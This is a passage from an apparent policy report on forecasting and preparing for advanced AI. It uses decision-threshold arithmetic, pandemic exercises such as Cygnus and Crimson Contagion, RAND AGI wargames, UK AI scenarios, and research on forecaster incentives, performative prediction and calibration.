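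The arithmetic is easy, but *C* and *L* can be hard to estimate. Many people argue that governments should prepare for AGI to arrive early because being unprepared would cost more than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept that the harms of being unprepared are vivid but warn that the costs of excessive caution are easy to overlook. A badly designed rule may favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. If a rule has a visible cost of 10 and a hidden cost of 30, including the hidden cost raises the threshold from 10 to 40 percent, and the two forecasters' dispute then affects the decision.

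A very large *L* causes a different problem. If a catastrophe would cost 100,000, spending 10 to avert it is worthwhile at any probability above one in 10,000, and no forecaster can reliably tell one in 10,000 from one in a million. Sarma and colleagues note that, taken to extremes, this reasoning can justify almost any spending on safety. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as employing people who know how to test AI systems. These measures repay part of their cost even if the catastrophe never happens. If a government recovers 8 of the 10 it spends, the real cost is 2, and the threshold for a loss of 100 falls from 10 percent to 2 percent.

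The person who decides may also face different losses than the people she decides for. Suppose a pandemic has a 20 percent chance of happening in the next ten years, and the country should prepare if that chance is above 10 percent. But a minister who expects to stay in her post for two years faces only about a 4 percent chance of a pandemic in that time. If she counts only losses that happen while she is in office, she will wait, and so may each of her successors.

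### Exercise Cygnus

Pandemic exercises show most clearly what happens when a government learns of a problem and does not fix it in time. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* reports that 42 of the 104 countries that answered a survey had tested their pandemic flu plans with a simulation in the previous five years, most of them with tabletop exercises. The review concludes that these exercises work only if governments carry out the recommendations.

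The United Kingdom ran one of the largest, Exercise Cygnus, from 18 to 20 October 2016. According to the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), more than 950 representatives, including people from the Department of Health and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, rehearsed the response to a severe flu pandemic. The government concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient" for such a pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons.

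One problem was a lack of spare capacity. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but the UK government recorded that local responders doubted whether social care could provide the support these patients needed. In March 2020, hospitals in England began discharging patients to make room for people with Covid-19. About 25,000 went to care homes within a month, and hospitals did not test all of them first.

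Exercise Cygnus led to action. A UK government analysis matched its 22 lessons to work by a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, a separate preparedness programme and the organisations' ordinary staff. Officials also drafted a pandemic flu bill, which became a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. The health department (DHSC) later stated in *About Exercise Cygnus* that the government had accepted every recommendation and had "taken forward" actions on all 22.

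A government can truthfully say that it has taken a task forward when it has only begun it. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of the 22 recommendations were still incomplete in Scotland when Covid-19 arrived, including expanding social care and checking that protective masks fitted staff. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that in 2018 and 2019 the government prioritised preparing for shortages of medicine, food and fuel, in case the country left the European Union without a deal, over the Cygnus recommendations.

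Peters reported in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* that, according to evidence given to the Covid-19 inquiry, central government had kept the findings of a pandemic simulation from local government. The findings included a warning about care homes. Local councils are responsible for social care in England, so keeping the findings from them would have left them unable to act on that warning.

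The Cygnus report also suggested that "consideration should be given" to reviewing the 2011 national flu strategy. This wording did not commit anyone to a review. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the strategy did not change under three health secretaries and was still in force when Covid-19 struck. It assumed that half the population might have symptoms and that 2.5 percent of them would die. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that meant up to 837,500 deaths. The planners aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. The inquiry found that when officials called the country well prepared, they meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

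Cygnus therefore tested how well the country could carry out a strategy that gave too little thought to prevention. Acting on all 22 lessons would have left hospitals and care homes better prepared, but would probably not have produced a large-scale system for testing people and tracing their contacts. Organisers who want an exercise to expose a bad strategy have to let the players reject it.

The inquiry also criticised the government for assessing risks without asking what the country could do about them, and called such an assessment "an academic exercise". A pandemic is less dangerous to a country that can test, trace and isolate people, so planners should start with the abilities they have and work out the risk from there. Those abilities also affect the decision threshold. A plan that costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100 is worth having if the probability of that loss is above 10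 percent. If the plan relies on nurses the country does not have and would avert a loss of only 20, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

To improve follow-up, the inquiry recommended that each government in the UK publish its findings within three months of a pandemic exercise and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Publication would help local councils and expose unfinished work, but a published plan can still lack a budget.

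### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise Crimson Contagion, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran from 13 to 16 August 2019, exposed gaps in funding and authority. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu virus from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council among the participants.

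| What HHS found | Why it would slow a response |
|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments | Departments would be unsure who was responsible for what |
| A flu pandemic did not count as a major disaster under the main federal disaster law | The federal disaster relief fund would probably not be available |
| HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain appeared | It would have to ask Congress for the money first, while other countries bought the supplies |
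| The country could not make enough vaccines, masks, needles or syringes | Imports would not fill the gap, because every country would need them at once |

HHS had a draft of the report by October 2019. On 9 December Robert Kadlec, the official in charge of the exercise, wrote to the participants asking them to work together on workable solutions that they could turn into policies and plans. His letter did not assign the strategic gaps to particular people or set deadlines for closing them. Participants could not close some of the gaps themselves, since only Congress could provide the $10 billion.

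Three weeks after the letter, on 30 December, American health officials learned of the outbreak in China. HHS issued the final report in January 2020. As HHS had warned, emergency funding was delayed. President Trump signed the first package, worth $8.3 billion, on 6 March, 67 days after officials learned of the outbreak.

HuffPost, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. The administration had four and a half months between the end of the exercise and the first news of the virus, which was too short to build factories but long enough to decide which department would lead or to ask Congress for a reserve fund. The majority on the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022) found that officials and outside experts had warned of planning deficiencies for decades. Better forecasts or more vivid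 scenarios would probably have made little difference to officials who had already heard the warning so often.

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion are famous because a pandemic followed. When a government fixes a problem that an exercise exposed, the disaster may be milder or pass unnoticed, and no inquiry investigates why. The two cases therefore show how follow-up fails, but not how often.

### Triggers for AI policy

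In a pandemic, officials can agree that an outbreak has begun once laboratories identify a new virus. Advanced AI may have no such moment, because a system can match experts at one task and fail at a simpler one. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should watch for different evidence in different policy areas.

| Policy area | What should prompt action | Reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
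| Security and safety | A demonstration that an AI system has a dangerous ability | A system that can help to design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it | Governments need access to unreleased systems and people who can test them |
| Innovation and competitiveness | Nothing in particular; support should be steady | Research programmes, training and computing centres take years to build, and stopping and starting wastes money | Without a trigger, officials have no agreed sign that they are spending too much |
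| Economic adjustment | Measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Governments can match their response to the size of the disruption | The programmes for helping workers take years to set up |

For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. They reason that a government loses little by learning to test AI systems too early, but may lose a great deal if a dangerous ability takes it by surprise. They admit that the areas overlap. An AI system that finds software flaws could both threaten computer networks and take work from security engineers.

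A trigger's usefulness depends on how much time it leaves to act. The official who faces a 40 percent chance of losing 100 could prepare now for 40. She could instead spend 3 on a monitoring system that always gives warning of the event and never raises a false alarm. If she prepares only after a warning, her expected cost is 3 + 0.4 × 40 = 19, about half as much. But if preparing takes two years and the warning comes six months ahead, she can't prevent the loss. Her expected cost is then 3 + 0.4 × 100 = 43, more than the 40 she would spend by preparing at once.

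Economic adjustment could run into this problem. If AI displaces workers over many years, a government can track job losses and respond. If AI automates much office work quickly, the figures will arrive too late for a government that has not yet designed a retraining scheme or passed a law on unemployment insurance. Sarma and colleagues recommend building these programmes in advance and using measured job losses only to decide when to start them. Even then, they doubt that retraining would be enough if few comparable new jobs appeared.

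Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. They explain that people find it hard to set the right threshold in advance, dispute its significance once AI has crossed it, and cannot foresee which response will fit the circumstances.

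They prefer triggers for reassessment, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event should make planners revise any assumption that AGI is a long way off, but neither would commit a government to a particular law.

AI's recent progress on software tasks shows that even a trigger for reassessment can be hard to apply. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for British policymakers, cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that leading AI systems can complete about half the time. The figure rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace it would pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, about eight months later. A planner who set a trigger at that level in early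 2026 might have expected it to take years to go off. *AI Scenarios 2030* also cautions that success on these tasks does not imply equal independence in real work, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether the trigger had gone off.

The argument against trip wires is weaker than it may seem. Governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed a law examination, so their inaction does not show that such promises fail. AI companies have made promises of this kind, and at least one has acted on them. Anthropic had committed to stricter protections for any model that could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. The company was able to act despite this uncertainty because it had already decided what to do and had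 the power to do it.

But the same company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and could have changed the rules. OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion in 2025. A government could commit to something between an automatic response and a vague promise to reconsider. When the indicator passes an agreed level, a named official would have to choose from a prepared list of options by a fixed date and publish the reasons. This would leave room for judgment but make it harder for the official to do nothing without explaining why.

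### RAND's Infinite Potential games

RAND's "Day After" games place players in a crisis where such triggers may already have gone off. As *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes, the players face an emergency for the United States that is also a sign that AI is about to transform the world. A facilitator playing the President's National Security Advisor leads a discussion of what the crisis means and how the government should respond.

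In the Two Moonshots scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, while an American company says it has already succeeded and asks Washington for support. Girven, a member of the game team, reports that even experienced policymakers struggled with the combination of technical and geopolitical uncertainty. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another game, in which players acted as the committee of senior officials who advise the President on national security.

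RAND turns the discussions into proposals. For example, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, propose better biological surveillance, closer monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI, and "playbooks" for using both in a crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest set of results so far, from 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. One scenario was about an economic crisis, and the other about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of their jobs faster than existing safety nets could handle. The paper's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the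 government has.

The agreement among the 26 games is weaker evidence than it seems. RAND gave the players scenarios in which advanced AI caused severe economic disruption, so they could be expected to worry about jobs. The games are better evidence about the government's ability to respond. If people who know how government works repeatedly look for a suitable tool and fail to find one, the government probably lacks one.

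Nothing RAND has reported about the games shows that they led to a decision. RAND presents the results as capabilities, playbooks and recommendations that the participants considered necessary, which gives officials a list of options. The players advise an imaginary President, and a real agency would still have to adopt and fund any proposal. Some players work in government and may have used what they learned, but outsiders cannot see whether they did. RAND also has other aims. *"Day After" AGI Games* says that RAND has run hundreds of these simulations to help people prepare for crises, and Girven describes them as a growing body of evidence on how people reason about AGI.

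An agency that wanted to act on the November report could estimate the cost of one proposal, such as a fast system for paying displaced workers, and the loss it would prevent. The agency would then know how likely sudden job losses would have to be to justify the system, and whether forecasters disagree enough to affect the decision.

### The British government's AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. It updated them in June 2026 with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The scenarios describe the world in 2030.

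| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organisations adopt AI widely, the economic gain is small, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is significant, many people lose their jobs, and security measures struggle to contain harms |
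| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, new kinds of work appear, and people still oversee most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | AI does most tasks without human oversight, many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Growth is substantial, many people lose their jobs, and AI systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks |

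To make the first set, the office identified five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. It discarded those that made no sense, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. The 2026 set uses the same method but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

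The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that a department can add its own policy and see how it fares. For example, few people would need a scheme to retrain office workers in Slow Burn, but it could work well in Augmented Growth, where there are new jobs to train for. In Transformation Economy, it might prepare people for jobs that AI is about to take. Officials could respond by making the scheme easy to expand and by planning income support for people whom retraining cannot help. The Covid-19 inquiry recommended a similar approach when it told governments to consider a range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case.

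The office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that more data or probability calculations cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. Departments do not need probabilities to choose a policy that works in all five scenarios or costs almost nothing. But a department considering an expensive precaution against Take-Off has to judge whether that scenario is likely enough to justify the expense. The scenarios do not help with that judgment, so the department would have to ask forecasters.

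Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that officials across government have used the earlier scenarios to test policies. She does not name a policy that changed as a result, and the office labels the document "not a statement of policy". The scenarios may have changed some plans, but the public cannot trace any particular decision to them. Departments could make such decisions traceable by recording which policies they tested, what they found and what they changed.

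### Rehearsals at AI companies

Company executives can act on an exercise more directly than RAND's players can, because they control the products. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might react to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for different circumstances, and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

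According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives see no chance that Congress will pass regulation now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. This is the closest the AI cases come to a traceable decision, and it concerns political strategy. Curi does not report that any company delayed a product, added a safeguard or moved budget because of a rehearsal. The companies may have made such decisions privately, and one news story about confidential planning is weak evidence either way.

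A rehearsal of this kind could make a company better at surviving a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. The company might lose its reputation and its freedom from regulation, while the public could lose electricity and water. If the company counts only its own losses, a catastrophe will have to be more likely before it considers an expensive safeguard worth buying than it would for the public.

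The executives are probably right that preparation before a crisis affects the law that follows, as the British government's use of its draft flu bill in 2020 suggests. When legislators have to act within weeks, an existing draft has an advantage over better ideas that nobody has written down. Some of the American proposals, including a bill that would require a "kill switch" for advanced AI, already have support from both parties and parts of the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. Government agencies and independent researchers could prepare and test their own drafts so that politicians would not have to rely on the companies' versions.

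## Where the four aims conflict

People who run an exercise to prompt a decision usually care which decision is made, and so do many of the experts who supply the forecasts, so they have a reason to report figures they do not believe. Honest forecasts can also become wrong when people act on them. Methods that broaden people's thinking or bring it into agreement can make their forecasts less accurate.

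### Influence and honest reporting

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who cares only about her score does best by stating her real belief. Suppose Karin also wants the government to regulate AI. She believes that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a serious accident within five years, and she knows that officials will worry more if she reports a higher figure. Let *p* be her belief, *r* the probability she reports, and *k* the value to her of each unit of reported probability, measured on the same scale as the score. If *k* is 0.2, raising her report by 10 points is worth 0.02 to her. Her expected loss is the expected Brier penalty minus the value of her influence:

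(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) − *kr*.

Differentiating with respect to *r* and setting the result to zero gives 2(*r* − *p*) − *k* = 0, so her best report is

*r* = *p* + *k*/2.

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.2, Karin reports 30 percent. The exaggeration raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.17 but gains her 0.02 in influence. At 40 percent, the extra penalty and the extra influence would both be 0.04, leaving her no better off than with an honest report. A small enough exaggeration always leaves her better off, because the extra penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration while the influence grows in proportion to it.

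The penalty is also weaker if nobody may ever score the forecast. If the chance of scoring is *m*, the exaggeration grows to *k*/(2*m*).

| What the forecaster believes | Value of influence (*k*) | Chance that anyone scores the forecast | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 100% | 30% |
| 20% | −0.2 (she opposes regulation) | 100% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 100% | 12% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 50% | 40% |
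| 20% | 0.2 | 10% | 100% |

Officials who received reports of 30 and 10 percent from the first two forecasters would think the forecasters disagreed about the danger, when they disagree only about regulation. The exaggeration distorts small probabilities most, turning 2 percent into 12. The last row resembles many forecasts about AGI, which people may not be able to score for decades. Conscience and reputation, which the formula leaves out, would keep most real forecasters from going as far as 100 percent, but the scoring rule would not.

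A forecast's influence on a decision can jump at a threshold. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely enough to justify renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 30 percent or more, the rental is worth 0.01 to the forecaster, and she is penalized by the square of the difference between her report and her belief. If she believes the chance is between 20 and 30 percent, she will report 30 percent, because this changes the decision and the penalty is smaller than her gain. If she believes it is lower, she will tell the truth.

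Boutilier proposes paying the expert an amount that cancels her interest in the decision. If the mayor knows about the family connection, she can pay the forecaster 0.01 whenever she chooses the park, so the forecaster gains nothing extra from the hall. If the mayor is unsure how much the forecaster stands to gain, she cannot guarantee honesty, but she can limit exaggeration by making the scoring rule harsher near the threshold.

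A government could hardly pay campaigners to stop caring about regulation, but it can reduce each person's influence by publishing only an average. If Karin is one of ten forecasters, her report has a tenth of the effect it would have alone, so *k* falls to 0.02 and her best report is 21 percent. Even if all ten share her aim, the average will be only one point too high if they do not coordinate. Sarma and colleagues also recommend keeping forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

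### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the traffic builds up. A disaster warning can also prove wrong because people act on it, but in that case they avoid the disaster. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, traces interest in this effect to the Biblical story of Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented and the city survived, which surprised Jonah.

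Suppose a harm is 30 percent likely if the government does nothing and 10 percent likely if it acts. Before a forecast is published, the government has a 20 percent chance of acting. The probability of harm is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26, so an honest forecaster publishes 26 percent. After ministers read the forecast, the chance that they will act rises to 80 percent, and the probability of harm falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. Publishing the forecast has made it inaccurate. If she published a hundred such warnings, about 14 of the harms would occur, and she would appear to have overstated the risk.

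In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people react to forecasts. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for this by finding a figure that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the proof with a drawing. The horizontal axis of a square shows the published forecast, from 0 to 100 percent, and the vertical axis shows the probability that results from publishing it. On the diagonal the two are equal. A line showing how people react starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and finishes at the right edge, on or below it. If the line has no jumps, it must touch or cross the diagonal, and a forecast at that point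 remains accurate after publication.

In the example, suppose the chance that the government acts rises steadily with the published forecast, from 20 percent if the forecaster publishes 0 percent to 80 percent if she publishes 26 percent. The forecast that stays accurate after the government responds to it is about 18 percent. At that figure, the government has a 61 percent chance of acting, and the probability of harm is 0.61 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.3, or about 18 percent. If she published 26 percent, the probability of harm would fall to 14 percent. Publishing the accurate forecast would therefore lead to about four more harms in every hundred such cases.

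The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can make people's reactions jump. Suppose the government has agreed to act whenever the published forecast is at least 20 percent. A forecast of 20 percent or more makes the harm 10 percent likely, and any lower forecast leaves it 30 percent likely, so no forecast can be right. A clear trigger makes it easier for officials to act, but it can make a correct public forecast impossible. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that correct forecasts may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

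Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can still be calibrated on average by choosing between figures at random, even when reactions to a forecast change abruptly. With the 20 percent trigger, she could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 19.9 or 20 percent. The government would act half the time, and the harm would happen in 20 percent of cases overall. Her forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated if 19.9 and 20 were treated as the same figure.

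She would be no use as a guide, however, because her forecasts would hardly differ between cases with a 10 percent risk and cases with a 30 percent risk. If she published 20 percent every time, the government would always act, and the harm would then be only 10 percent likely. She would overstate the danger by 10 percentage points each time, yet her average Brier score would improve from 0.16 to 0.10. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

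### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Belief in a forecast can also help make it come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. He subsequently revised the rate to every two years. Chip companies came to treat the trend, known as Moore's law, as the pace they had to match. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that didn't keep up would fall behind its rivals. The American chip industry's association used the trend as a baseline for its roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments plan together. Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without Moore's law.

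The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", reserved it for beliefs that are false until people act on them. Moore's law described a real trend from the start, but it poses the same problem for a forecaster. Suppose an industry has an 80 percent chance of meeting a target if companies believe in it and invest, and a 30 percent chance if they do not. A forecaster whom everyone believes would be equally well calibrated publishing either figure. To choose between them, she has to consider which future would be better, and her Brier score does not measure that.

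Forecasts of AGI may be partly self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts to attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, and pessimistic ones to slow it by discouraging investment. The biggest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure in 2025. This spending may not be independent evidence that AGI is close, as some people treat it, because the companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, and counting both may mean counting the same belief twice.

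A forecast of disaster could also be self-fulfilling, as some critics of AI 2027 worried. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, warns that a bleak prediction that people trust could cause panic, a scramble for resources or a feeling that effort is pointless.

A forecaster who cares only about her score may still have a reason to misreport her beliefs. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies events whose probability moves part of the way towards whatever the forecaster publishes. Suppose she believes an event is 20 percent likely, and the probability moves a fifth of the way towards her published figure. If she publishes 20 percent, the probability stays at 20 percent and her expected penalty is 0.16. If she publishes 10 percent, the probability falls to 18 percent and her expected penalty falls to 0.154. She knows that 10 percent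 is wrong, but publishing it makes the event easier to predict.

Chan proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw in such cases, unless the forecaster believes the chance is 50 percent or is certain of the outcome. Chan proposes instead to pay forecasters a fixed fee and fine them if an audit finds that they misreported. This requires an auditor who can tell what the forecaster should have said. An economist who falsified inflation data might leave documents that an auditor could check, but nobody could audit a forecast of AGI in 2040 in the same way.

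### Conditional forecasts as a remedy

The forecaster who warned of a 26 percent risk could instead have published two figures, 30 percent if the government does nothing and 10 percent if it acts. Both stay true whatever ministers do after reading them. Ministers could also see how much action would reduce the risk, which they can't see from the single figure. *Save 2050* recommends this kind of wording for the same reason, and suggests presenting several scenarios side by side so that nobody thinks one of them is inevitable.

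Judges can score only the forecast whose condition comes true, so a forecaster in Karin's position has more room to exaggerate. She can overstate the danger of doing nothing and understate the danger that remains after action, and only one of these misstatements can lower her score.

Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. Governments tend to act on the threats that worry them most, so the threats they act on differ from the ones they ignore. The table shows an invented set of threats, half severe and half mild.

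| | Chance of harm if the government acts | Chance of harm if it does nothing | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe threats | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Mild threats | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| All threats, if the government chose by lottery | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| All threats, as the government really chooses | 18% | 14% | 50% |

Acting reduces the risk from every threat, but the government acts mostly on severe threats, so harm follows action more often than inaction. A forecaster who reported an 18 percent chance of harm after action and 14 percent after inaction would get the best possible score, but a minister who read those figures might conclude that acting makes things worse. Alexander's example of the election and the bad economy has the same structure.

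One solution is to ask for separate forecasts for severe and mild threats. Another is to ask what would happen if the government chose by lottery, which brings back the original 10 and 30 percent. Governments seldom choose that way, so judges can rarely check the answers. Sometimes an agency can use a real lottery, for example by testing a new inspection regime in randomly chosen districts. It cannot do this with a single national decision about AGI, so the forecasters' reasoning then matters more than their scores.

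### Open minds and calibration

Scenario planners want people to take more possibilities seriously, but probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so anyone who raises their estimate for one outcome must lower it for others. Tetlock tested whether people do this in experiments he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Tetlock's research for the book divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and found that foxes usually forecast better. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, he asked experts to imagine a range of futures for Canada, including a possible breakup, and for Japan's economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, they rated nearly every outcome as more likely, and the average expert's total for Canada was 158 percent. They also raised their probabilities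 for events that did not happen. The exercise most affected foxes who specialised in the country they were considering. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the stranger stories.

An expert who asks herself whether Canada will break up is considering one vague possibility. If she imagines Quebec leaving, then the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario, then Alberta turning towards the United States, each story is vivid enough that she gives it some probability. But she forgets to subtract that from the probability of the duller outcome, in which Canada stays together.

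Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100 percent does not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 75 percent chance that Canada stays whole, 15 percent that one province leaves and 10 percent that the country falls apart. After the exercise she says 70, 48 and 40, which add up to 158. Dividing each by 1.58 gives about 44, 30 and 25 percent. Her probability that the country falls apart is now two and a half times what it was, although she has learned no new facts about Canada.

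Scenario planners can answer that they never asked for probabilities, only for plausible stories. On this view, a total of 158 percent is an error in estimates that planners do not try to produce. They would also rather a manager overestimate the chance of a break-up than never think about it. Schoemaker's argument that planners use one bias to counter another even implies that scenarios should raise people's estimates of neglected outcomes.

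The experiments are also a harsh test because Canada did not break up, so any exercise that made people take a break-up more seriously was bound to hurt their accuracy. The same exercise might have improved the forecasts of experts on the Soviet Union in 1988. But probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent are a mistake whatever happens, and they can change what people do. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 20 percent, an exercise that raises a manager's estimate from 10 to 25 percent without new evidence leads her to take it for no good reason. Scoblic criticised both camps in an interview for Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020). He said some forecasters assume a good enough model can reveal the future, while some scenario planners talk as though nothing constrains it.

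The Good Judgment Project tested a way to get the benefits of imagination without the errors. In the first year of the IARPA contest, it randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and organise them with decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change or let the probabilities of rival outcomes add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

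The table gives average Brier scores for questions that were open for at least a month. The researchers summed the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so the scores for yes-or-no questions are twice what they would be on the scale used so far.

| Volunteers | Training | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Working alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
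| Working alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Across the experiment, people with scenario training forecast better than people with no training, and people with probability training did better still. In the groups shown here, scenario training helped most in the first week, which suggests that imagining alternatives is most useful when people know little. The researchers kept only probability training for the second year.

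These results do not contradict Tetlock's, because the volunteers had learned to avoid the error his experts made. They suggest that an organiser can reduce the conflict with little effort by having participants check that their probabilities add up to 100% and look up how often similar things have happened. But a 45-minute course is much less absorbing than two days immersed in a story, and the questions closed after 102 days on average. Nobody knows whether the same advice would prevent the error in a long workshop about the 2040s.

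### Agreement and range

A group that moves towards one answer usually drops the outlying cases, which a planner may need most. Suppose ten engineers advise a town on how high the worst flood of the next 50 years will be. Eight say 2 metres. The other two, who have studied how the river behaves when ice blocks it, say 4. The town plans a 2.5-metre wall. Building it high enough for a 4-metre flood would cost 10 units more and avert a loss of 100.

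If the town trusts each engineer equally, a 4-metre flood is 20 percent likely. That is above the 10 percent decision threshold, so the town should build the higher wall. If the organisers instead press for agreement, the engineers may settle on the average of 2.4 metres, which none of them expected, and the lower wall will seem sufficient. The agreed figure could still look accurate, because it misses by only 40 centimetres if the eight engineers who expected 2 metres are right.

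The engineers' agreement would also be weaker evidence if they had all trained together or relied on the same old survey. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI, since the people who forecast AGI and those who build AI often know one another and share incentives, so they may err in the same direction.

People can learn from one another without having to agree. In the IARPA contest, volunteers who discussed questions in teams forecast more accurately than volunteers who saw only the distribution of other people's forecasts, who in turn did better than those who worked alone. Team members could criticise one another's reasoning, but each submitted their own forecast. A Delphi organiser could do something similar by publishing the first-round answers next to the final ones, with the reasons of anyone who still disagreed with the group.

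Sarma and colleagues suggest keeping different views about AGI separate instead of averaging them. They describe three broad positions. "Scaling maximalists" think present methods and more computing power will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AI needs new ideas first, which puts AGI in the 2030s or 2040s for some and the 2050s or later for others. "Economic skeptics" may expect AGI soon but think it will take until the 2040s or later to transform the economy. An agency given only an average date of about 2040 would not learn that some experts think it has a few years to prepare.

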